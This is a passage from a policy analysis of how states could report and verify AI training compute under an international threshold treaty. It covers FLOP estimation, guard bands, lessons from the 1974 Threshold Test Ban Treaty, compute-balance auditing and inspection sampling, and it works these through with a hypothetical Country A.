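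Inspectors also check different things in different categories. For Schedule 2 chemicals, one of their particular aims is to check that declared production levels are right, which would be difficult without a figure. For the others, their particular aim is to check that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group. A range is enough for that, since its main use is to show which sites they may visit.

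The convention combines ranges for Schedule 3 sites with figures for whole countries. Each state declares the total quantity of every Schedule 3 chemical that it produced, imported and exported. That total reveals little about any one plant if the country has many, but nearly everything if it has only one. Country A has only one declared cluster, so a national total for its training compute would reveal the cluster's total, and reporting that cluster's work in bins would do little to hide it.

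Under the annex, other states can ask the treaty's Technical Secretariat for a list of Schedule 3 sites with their locations, owners, main activities and chemicals, but the Secretariat does not have to include the production ranges.

### Why unchecked reports turn out coarse anyway

Exact figures reported under a treaty could disclose no more than bins would. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender who knows an amount and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. The sender can claim anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check. Crawford and Sobel prove that if their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the amount. The closer their interests are, the more informative the report can be. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original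 proof but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver can believe some of what the sender says because the sender wants to shift the receiver's belief by only a limited amount, and an extreme lie would overshoot. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture contrasts the model with a job interview, where asking applicants how good they are is useless because they all give the same answer. They do so because each wants to seem as good as possible.

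Lecture slides from Columbia University work through an example with evenly spread amounts and losses that grow with the square of the error. The example can be applied to compute on the same scale from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, with a declaring party that wants the verifier to act as if each run were d decades smaller than it was. In the slides' solution, each range must be 4d decades shorter than the one below it. If the party wants its runs to look about a third of their true size, d is 0.5 and each range must be two decades shorter than the last. Only two ranges fit into five decades, the lower 3.5 decades long and the upper 1.5. The most informative report that the verifier could believe would then be a flag with its threshold at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

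Five ranges are believable only if d is less than an eighth, meaning the party wants its runs to look at most about 25% smaller than they are. A figure is believable only if there is no conflict of interest. The ranges also narrow towards the top, contrary to the usual advice to use wide top bins. A party that wants to look small has little reason to exaggerate, so the verifier can give more weight to its admissions of large amounts. If the party wanted to look strong instead, the wide ranges would be at the top.

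A real compute agreement would break some of these assumptions. The verifier could check at least some claims, and a state caught lying would face consequences. The introduction to Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes Crawford and Sobel's approach from an older one in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. The lesson for drafters therefore applies only when nobody is going to check the figures, in which case asking for two significant digits adds precision that the verifier has no good reason to trust.

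If parties can prove their amounts, those far below the line have a reason to volunteer their figures. The verifier may then suspect that anyone who gives only a flag is close to the line. This gives the next-lowest party a reason to volunteer its figure too, and so on, until the verifier can learn almost as much from a party's silence as from a number. Country A, at 92% of the line, would be among the last to disclose its figure. An agreement that relies on flags should probably forbid parties to volunteer figures, or at least have them do so privately.

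### How sensitive is capacity?

Flags, bins and figures can also describe the clusters themselves, and experts disagree about how much harm such reports could do. Baker and colleagues worry less about a list of clusters than about a declaration of how they are used. They argue that the list isn't directly useful to a competitor, and they think deterrence and physical shielding would reduce the risk of an enemy using it to choose targets. They are also fairly relaxed about simple compliance results, because a spy could extract very little else from a test that returns only "pass" or "fail".

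Daley worries more about simple results accumulating. A series of them may show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and records of when chips are available or out of service may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can combine these with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications, and store them to analyse again later with better AI. Daley thinks even a monitor checking only whether a run stayed below the line might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and usage records, and so learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

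Suppose a rival concluded from heat and power readings that a single job had occupied Country A's whole cluster for 30 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. A's flag shows that no run exceeded 10^25 operations, so the rival would know that the chips ran at less than 39% of their peak speed. The rival could not have learned this from the readings or the flag alone.

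The two views conflict less than they first appear to. Baker and colleagues compare a list of clusters with a full account of models, data and code, and Daley could agree that the list is less sensitive but still think it dangerous. The comparison also doesn't establish how sensitive a bare FLOP count would be. A FLOP count is much safer to disclose than a full declaration of use because it contains no algorithms, but it reveals more about posture than the list of clusters does.

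The answer also depends on whose chips they are. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to a rival knowing where all their chips are, because the locations could help someone plan a cyberattack even in peacetime. They expect businesses to mind much less. Satellites can usually see A's cluster, so a rival learns little when A declares it. A rival would learn far more from a register of the 1.1 million chips in China that outsiders cannot match to an owner.

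Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, which means designing the monitoring so that the compliance result can be shared without revealing the surrounding secrets, and so that the inspected state can verify what the monitors collected and kept. He says that whether this can work against a determined government is a conjecture. Without it, he expects a vicious circle in which states that fear spying release less data, their rivals become less certain that they are complying, and the rivals' domestic critics demand more intrusive checks.

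He doesn't think technical work alone can decide how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed the inspections.

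## Deciding whether a run near the line has crossed it

Country A's figure of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its largest run is an estimate. Erben and colleagues stress that every practical way of counting a run's operations is approximate, because driver settings, compilers and chip instruction sets all affect the total. If the true count is 9% higher than A thinks, the run crossed the line and A's flag is false, even though A filed it in good faith.

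### Two ways to estimate a run

A developer can work out the size of a run from the hardware it used:

C = N × H × L × U

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in operations per second, L the length of the run in seconds, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieved. Suppose A's run occupied all 10,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days (2.592 × 10^6 seconds) at 36% utilisation. Then

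C = 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 0.36 = 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A should know the chips, their speed and the dates quite precisely, but utilisation is harder to determine. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. If A's chips really ran at 40%, the same 30 days would give 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

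The alternative is to ignore the chips and count the arithmetic that the model needs:

C = 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are the word fragments into which developers divide text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on its way forward through the model. It costs about four more when the software works backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters. If A's model has 100 billion parameters and A trained it on 15.3 trillion tokens, then

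C = 6 × 10^11 × 1.53 × 10^13 = 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, P counts only those active parameters. The formula also leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant words in long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is about 6% low. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and the gap would presumably be wider for a model trained mostly on them.

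Erben and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. In their own comparison of 23 models, the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The standard deviation was 0.68, which suggests that the difference can exceed a factor of two.

They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but their annex recommends the harmonic mean. The difference is tiny, but it could decide a case. If A's hardware estimate were 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and its parameter estimate 1.09 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below. A treaty has to specify which average to use, and it should also require parties to compare the amount with the line before rounding it. Otherwise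 a run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would be rounded to 1.0 × 10^25 and would no longer be above the line.

### What a small error does to a flag

If A declares 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that actually used 1.01 × 10^25, the figure is off by about 10%, and the verifier still has roughly the right idea of what A did. The same error makes A's flag false, because the run crossed the 10^25 line. Flags are more robust than figures when a run is far from the line. A's smallest run, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would need an error of more than a factor of three to change its flag, while any error changes a figure.

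Erben and colleagues are fairly relaxed about errors because compute thresholds are meant to separate orders of magnitude. They argue that mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 makes little difference. Both of those runs are well past the EU's threshold anyway. Their view is reasonable for a regulator choosing which models to examine, but less reassuring when one state must decide whether another has violated an agreement.

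In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. It also wants each notice to explain how the developer estimated the compute and to give the amount to two significant figures, though the second figure means little with a 30% margin of error.

On these terms, the true size of A's run is between 0.7 and 1.3 times its estimate, or between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A would not have to notify, even though the run may have crossed the line, because notification under the guidelines depends on the estimate itself. A developer whose estimate is below the line is expected only to watch its usage closely.

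### Guard bands

A treaty between rivals might instead give the verifier the benefit of the doubt by using a guard band, a margin below the line within which a run counts as having crossed it. If the true amount can be up to 30% above the estimate, the band has to start at 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the estimate can be up to 30% below the true amount, the band has to start lower, at 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty therefore needs to specify which amount the 30% is measured against.

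The table shows how the band depends on the margin. The last column uses the earlier assumption that runs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

| Margin of error | Possible size of A's run (FLOP) | Guard band starts at (FLOP) | Share of runs below the line that fall in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.6 to 9.8 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8.3 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 1.4% |
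| 30% | 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 3.8% |
| Factor of two | 4.6 × 10^24 to 1.84 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 10% |

The drawback is false positives. If the true amount is equally likely to be anywhere within the 30% margin, about three quarters of the runs in the band are below the line. A's run has about a 64% chance of being below it, but A would have to declare that it had crossed the line. For a reporting line, this means some unnecessary paperwork and perhaps a false alarm. The problem is much more serious for a cap, because A would lose the use of almost a quarter of the compute the treaty allows it.

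A could get out of the band by measuring well enough to bring its margin below 8.7%. If a treaty let each party use the margin it could demonstrate, parties would have a reason to keep good records. Without that incentive, they would probably plan their runs around 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A attestation could also allow a third answer, "too close to call", but this would place A's run within a range of 30% and convey about 5.5 bits, compared with 0.74 for the plain flag. Giving one answer for every run above 7.7 × 10^24 discloses much less, about 1.2 bits.

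If the declaring party reports a figure, it doesn't need to apply a guard band, because the verifier can decide how much uncertainty to allow for.

### Rules for awkward runs

Many disputes about borderline runs will probably be about which compute to count rather than how accurately a party counted it. The European Commission's guidelines start from the broad principle that developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but then address a long list of exceptions. A treaty would need its own rules for at least six situations.

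**Number format.** An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. If A had trained in 8-bit arithmetic, with the same dates and utilisation, its run would have been 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with the same number of operations in different formats have nearly the same abilities. If a run mixes formats and the records don't show how much of it used each, they would assume it all used the fastest, which may overcount the operations.

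They are less strict about experimental models that replace most multiplications with simple one-bit operations. For these, they suggest the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, a number they derive from energy use. A's run would then count as about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A treaty would be safer if it counted every arithmetic operation once, whatever its type, precision or energy use.

**Failed and restarted runs.** The Commission excludes exploratory work that helps a model only through what the staff learned from it, and Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches. That leaves the run that goes wrong halfway. Suppose A found a fault on day 20, went back to the copy it had saved on day 12, and repeated the eight days. Its chips would have worked for 38 days and performed 1.17 × 10^25 operations, but only 30 days of that work would have shaped the final model. The hardware method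 gives the larger total and the parameter method the smaller one. (Ordinary chip failures matter far less. Meta's chips failed about every three hours while it trained Llama 3, at an estimated cost of 1% of utilisation.)

A treaty should apply the line to the computation that produced any saved model. The party should list repeated computation separately, so that the return still accounts for all the chips' time. An abandoned run that crossed the line by itself should count too, since a party could otherwise exempt any large run by calling it a failure.

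**Later fine-tuning.** The EU adds up all the compute a developer uses to train a model, so A would cross the line if it used another 8 × 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning, less than a tenth of what it had already used. DeepSeek used around 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training of this sort.

A different rule applies when a second developer modifies the model. That developer generally takes on the duties of a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute. It could add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to A's model, for a total of 1.22 × 10^25, and apparently neither developer would have to notify anyone. A treaty could close this gap by requiring a running total of the compute used to train each set of parameters, whoever trains them, and making the party that takes the total over the threshold report it. Anyone who passed on a model would then have to include its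 total.

Combined models need a similar rule. If A averaged the parameters of its three models into one, the European Commission would add up their compute and get 1.82 × 10^25 FLOP, as would Erben and colleagues. But if A used the three as components of a larger model, Erben and colleagues would count only the biggest, at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, though they concede that developers could hide compute this way. A treaty should use the sum and count any shared ancestor once.

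Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. If the text isn't publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the samples the developer discards. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute because a developer can reuse the text for any model, much like text it buys, though they acknowledge that the Act's recitals list synthetic data among the things to count.

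The choice could decide A's case. Suppose an existing model with 100 billion parameters generated 5 trillion tokens, and A kept the best tenth for its largest run. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 10^24 FLOP, and counting all of it would bring the run to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The kept text would be only 3% of A's training data. A might also have recorded the work under "serving existing models", where it would look ordinary.

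Some training methods use nearly all their compute to generate data. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11. Even Erben and colleagues count the compute used to choose moves, because the games depended on the model's state at the time. A treaty should count all compute used to generate data, including compute for discarded samples, towards every model trained on that data. It should exempt public data only if the party didn't create it. Otherwise, parties could lower their counts by publishing their data.

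A's run uses about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it reaches the guard band after 25 days and the line after 32.5. If A decided on day 29 to extend the run to day 33, the run would cross the line and finish within four days of the decision. Under the EU's two-week rule, A's notice could arrive after the run had ended.

That may be acceptable for a reporting line but is too late for a cap. A treaty with a cap should require the developer to submit an amended forecast as soon as the plan changes, and to pause at the guard band until the verifier has received the forecast. Some developers may eventually train continuously, with no planned end. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring these developers to give notice once they commit to a schedule that will cross the line within a set time.

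A run that spans two reporting periods can exceed the threshold in total while staying below it in each period. Suppose A starts a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP 20 days before a period ends, using 6.2 × 10^24 in that period and 5.8 × 10^24 in the next. If each return covered only its own 90 days, both flags would read "none". The count therefore has to begin at the start of the run, and the party should report the crossing in the period when it happens. A return that gives figures should include the run's total so far as well as the new amount. A return that uses bins should label each run, or the verifier may mistake one run for two.

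### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 on a limit on the yield of nuclear tests, but they did not put in place the exchange of data needed to measure tests against it. They spent much of the 1980s arguing about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the choice of limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. The director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations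 abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. The treaty's limit didn't take effect until 1976, and both sides were free to test larger weapons until then.

Weapon designers can't predict a weapon's explosive yield exactly, so the Soviet side suggested an understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not be violations. They would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the full text of the understanding.

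Neither side defined "slight", and the Americans deliberately left it undefined. In a 1976 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft instructed the US ambassador not to commit to how large a breach was permissible. He also decided that the United States would keep testing weapons designed for up to 150 kilotons. A weapon designed for exactly the limit will presumably exceed it about as often as it falls short, so the policy made breaches likely. Scowcroft asked for measures to reduce that risk.

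Measurement caused the bigger quarrel. The Americans estimated Soviet yields from the strength of seismic waves, using a formula based on their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet sites transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The Americans had reason to expect this, because the Nevada formula had given a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they set off in Alaska in 1965.

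As soon as the limit took effect, US Air Force analysts began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction for geology. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, so legal tests near the limit still looked like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) described Soviet violations as fact.

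Seismologists mostly disagreed with the charges that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charges on a failure to account for the geology. Van der Vink and Paine add that even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests were estimated at above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal. They aren't neutral, since they accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of exaggerating the uncertainty to avoid a complete test ban, but their statistical point doesn't depend on that accusation.

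As a remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, so that the other could correct its formula. But the exchange depended on ratification, and US senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests. The exchange did not take place until 1988.

A verifier could make the same kind of mistake about compute. Suppose it didn't know A's utilisation and assumed 50%, as the European Commission does in its worked examples. It would put A's largest run at 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP and accuse A of hiding a crossing. Repeating the estimate wouldn't help, because every run on that cluster would look too large by the same proportion. A treaty should require the equivalent of a calibration test from the first day, with A running a job of known size while the verifier watches.

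Random error is easier to reduce. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, van der Vink and Paine give their combined factor as K^(1/√Z). Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are therefore accurate to within a factor of 1.5 when combined. If A's hardware and parameter estimates were independent and each accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the combined factor would be about 1.2, and the guard band could start at 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^24.

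American officials also misdescribed what the uncertainty meant. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and was just as likely to measure over 600, so no government could plan to cheat by relying on a low measurement.

President Reagan wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it. His administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of two for seismology. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch it used on an American test. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department insisted that the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency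 TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit.

The two governments agreed on a new protocol in June 1990. According to FAS, it provided for shock-wave measurement of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of any test above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

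The protocol's lower lines are a better model for compute than a guard band that treats a party as having crossed the line. The other side could closely measure a test above 50 kilotons without treating it as suspicious, and the limit for a violation stayed at 150. With the same ratios and a line of 10^25 FLOP, inspection would begin at about 2.3 × 10^24 and close measurement at about 3.3 × 10^24. Inspectors could visit for all three of A's runs and would measure the two larger ones. That's more intrusive than a band starting at 7.7 × 10^24, but A would never have to sign a declaration that was probably false.

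The understanding on breaches transfers less well to compute, because an explosion is over in an instant, whereas a training run grows for weeks and its developer can stop it on any day. A compute treaty could reasonably excuse a party that miscounted by less than the agreed margin, but hardly one that watched its run approach a cap and let it continue.

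## What an auditor can check with each form of report

Country A could count the operations in its three declared runs correctly and still be hiding a fourth. To rule that out, an auditor must check that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips could have done. The auditor can do this by subtracting the declared operations from the chips' capacity if the return gives figures, but needs other evidence if it gives only flags.

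### The compute balance

Baker and colleagues call this check compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how it would work at a data centre. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier confirms the entries. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours are left over for a violation. Measured in FLOP, the balance is

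R = N × H × T × U − D

N is the number of chips, H is their peak speed and U is their utilisation, as in the hardware estimate of a single run. T is the length of the reporting period in seconds, D is the total of the declared uses, and R is what remains after subtracting D from N × H × U × T. If R is smaller than the threshold, the declared chips could not also have performed a separate, hidden run above the threshold.

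A's cluster has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^18 operations per second, and 90 days is 7.776 × 10^6 seconds. At 40% utilisation the cluster could have delivered

9.89 × 10^18 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Party A declared 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training and serving. At about 40% utilisation, its chips could have delivered 3.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves 4.6 × 10^24 unaccounted for. That is less than half the reporting line of 10^25 FLOP, so A passes. At 60% utilisation, the same chips could have delivered 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the unaccounted remainder would be about twice the reporting line. A stops passing if the auditor assumes utilisation above about 47%.

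The table shows the largest remainder that each form of return would leave possible.

| Assumed utilisation | Capacity over 90 days (FLOP) | Remainder with figures | Largest remainder with bins | Largest remainder with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

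Flags give the auditor no quantities to subtract from A's capacity, so all of that capacity stays unexplained. Bins that each cover a factor of ten are hardly better, because A's three runs and its serving could add up to as little as 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To be sure of passing at 40% utilisation, A would need bins with edges no more than a factor of 1.26 apart, or ten bins for every factor of ten. Bins that narrow would reveal much of what bins are meant to keep secret.

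A cluster of fewer than about 2,170 H100-equivalents couldn't complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days even at 60% utilisation, so its size alone supports a flag of "none" for a run that began and ended in that period. Scher and Thiergart would exempt facilities incapable of large runs from closer monitoring, though they worry that developers will learn to combine many small sites. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier needs no information about how chips are used if the agreement only limits how many a party may own.

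### Why utilisation matters so much

Each percentage point of average utilisation adds 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP to A's total over the period. If the true average was 34%, the declared work accounts for all of A's computation. The three training runs would have occupied the whole cluster for 59 days at 36% utilisation, and serving would have filled the other 31 days at about 30%. But A could have filed the same return after running all its declared work at 60%, finishing in 51 days, and using the remaining 39 for a secret run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

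For this reason Baker and colleagues have the verifier assume that a party used its chips efficiently. But utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, so an honest party with mediocre engineers may be unable to account for its chips. They suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and perhaps helping the party to reach it. A government might be reluctant to help a rival train models more efficiently. Baker and colleagues think payment could make this easier to accept, and note that the possible gains are limited.

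A verifier could narrow the range by using sensors to measure the power that the chips draw, then multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That ratio depends on the number format, how often the chips fetch data from memory, and the temperature, so one power reading may be consistent with several quite different workloads.

The two sides of the balance must also count the same operations. Developers often recompute intermediate results during training to save memory. If A recomputed the whole forward pass, its chips would perform eight operations per parameter per token, where the standard formula counts six. A verifier that estimated operations from power use but calculated A's training compute with the formula would find 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, although A had hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement cap the ratio of operations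 the chips perform to operations the model strictly needs.

A verifier might also be able to count chip-hours without estimating utilisation. It would learn what pattern of power use and data traffic each declared job should produce, then count the chip-hours that show that pattern. However, a cheat might be able to squeeze a job into fewer hours while preserving its pattern, and nobody has established how hard that would be.

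### Checking the declared uses

The balance is reliable only if D is true, and a party with something to hide would want to make D as large as possible. If A had secretly trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, it could add the same amount to its serving entry and the remainder would look unchanged.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to inflate a declaration. A party could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code padded with useless calculations it never ran, or report serving a model to produce outputs it could predict with less computation. A verifier could look for duplicates and inspect the code with software, but Baker and colleagues consider the padded code the hardest of these to catch. Cruder lies might fail a simple plausibility check, and their example is a large AI company that says it spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

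The main proposed check is for the verifier to rerun randomly chosen parts of a job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this check. It is far more intrusive than reporting a figure, because the operator must give the verifier enough information to rerun the work, including the code. Scher and Thiergart think this code could become some of the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The reported figures make the balance possible, but a party that agrees to report them may have to disclose much more before the verifier can believe them.

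The verifier should count an entry's operations as part of the remainder until it has confirmed the entry. At 40% utilisation, A's remainder of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP is reassuring. But if nobody has checked its serving, which accounts for another 8 × 10^24, the unexplained total is 1.26 × 10^25 and A could have hidden a run above the line. The declared training runs need checking too, because A could have under-reported one instead of hiding a whole run. Another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the remainder, would have put its largest run over the line.

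Without seeing the code, a verifier could try to tell training from serving by power use and data traffic, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training as serving, for example by accepting a 20% slowdown. They are more hopeful about dividing chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The pods could still answer users' questions in text, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras.

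This would let A keep its serving figure private. At 40% utilisation, A needs about 2,600 of its 10,000 chips for serving. If it put those 2,600 in pods, the verifier could leave them out of the balance and compare the other 7,400 with the training figures alone. The remainder would still be 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But the pods might be too slow for services that handle images or video, and A couldn't easily move chips between training and serving.

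### How remainders add up

A remainder of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP is too small for a hidden run above the threshold, but a run can last longer than one reporting period. If A has the same remainder in three consecutive periods, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which could hide a violation even though each return passes by itself. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of these remainders over the longest time a hidden run could plausibly take.

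Remainders also add up across sites. Three clusters like A's would have a combined remainder of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a single period. Splitting a run between distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think that a cheater would probably do it once an agreement prohibits large runs, and that clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run.

A party could also combine several kinds of cheating by slightly understating a declared run, doing some undeclared work on declared chips, and doing the rest on chips it never declared. Baker and colleagues suggest setting lower lines for the separate parts of the check, such as half the overall line for declared work and half for undeclared work, and splitting the line again wherever they divide a part further. They divide undeclared work between known and hidden clusters. Applied strictly, this leaves a quarter of the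 overall line, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for the remainder on A's declared cluster. A would fail at 40% utilisation and pass only if the verifier accepted 37% or less.

Larger clusters make the problem much worse, because the uncertainty grows with capacity while the threshold stays fixed. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, one percentage point of utilisation equals 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, so an error of 1.3 points could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on external sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction of compute isn't a major concern, but for a frontier laboratory under a threshold this low, even a small fraction would be a concern.

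An auditor also can't use the balance to detect chips that are missing from the register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. Its search covered only large, visible sites, so a determined verifier could presumably find more.

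### Choosing which sites to inspect

No verifier can check everything, so it has to choose where to send its inspectors. If all the sites have returned the same flag, the fairest method is to draw them at random. With N sites, of which m are hiding something, a random draw of n sites includes at least one of the guilty ones with probability

P = 1 − (N − m choose n) ÷ (N choose n)

where "N choose n" means the number of different ways to pick n things out of N. Suppose a country has 40 declared sites and the verifier can inspect four. If one site is cheating, the probability is 4 in 40, or 10%. If two are cheating, it is 19%. Repeating the draw every quarter gives a 34% chance of visiting a single guilty site within a year. For a 90% chance in one round, inspectors would have to visit 36 of the 40. All these numbers also assume that an inspector at the right site will find the evidence. If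 inspectors miss it half the time, the 10% becomes 5%.

Knowing cluster sizes improves the verifier's odds somewhat, even when the returns contain only flags. If 15 of the 40 sites are too small to reach the threshold alone, the verifier can concentrate on the other 25, and the chance of picking a single violating site rises to 16%.

With figures, inspectors can go first to the sites with the largest remainders. A cheat may try to keep its remainder small by inflating its declared uses, so the verifier should keep some visits random. Suppose it sends three inspections to the sites with the largest remainders and draws the fourth from the other 37. If the cheat always stays out of the top three, its chance of being visited is 2.7%, compared with 10% if all four sites were chosen at random. Using the figures this way is therefore better than random selection if the chance that the cheat's remainder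 is in the top three is more than only about 7.5%. This assumes that large remainders are related to cheating, but the biggest honest sites will also tend to have large ones because they have more chips. The verifier would do better to rank sites by how far each remainder exceeds what measurement error could explain.

Inspectors could also sample chips instead of sites. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each AI chip save a fingerprint of its memory at random times, about once every ten days. During training, this memory holds part of the model. An inspector who finds a fingerprint from late in an illegal run can match it to the developer's training records and prove the violation from a single chip. The number of chips to inspect over the length of the run is roughly

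s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

where p is the chance of success that the verifier wants and q is the chance that any one inspected chip holds incriminating evidence.

For A's cluster, a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a full year would need at least 317 of the 10,000 chips. Each chip involved has a 95% chance of having saved a fingerprint in the last 30 days, so q is about 3%. Inspectors would need to examine about 75 chips a year for a 90% chance of success. This would catch only a run that reached twice the threshold, because a fingerprint saved before the run crossed the threshold doesn't prove that it did. To catch a run at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to set the target at half that amount and examine about 150 chips a year.

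Those numbers are manageable for one cluster. For the whole world, Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year and 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. There are now about twice as many chips, though many are slower.

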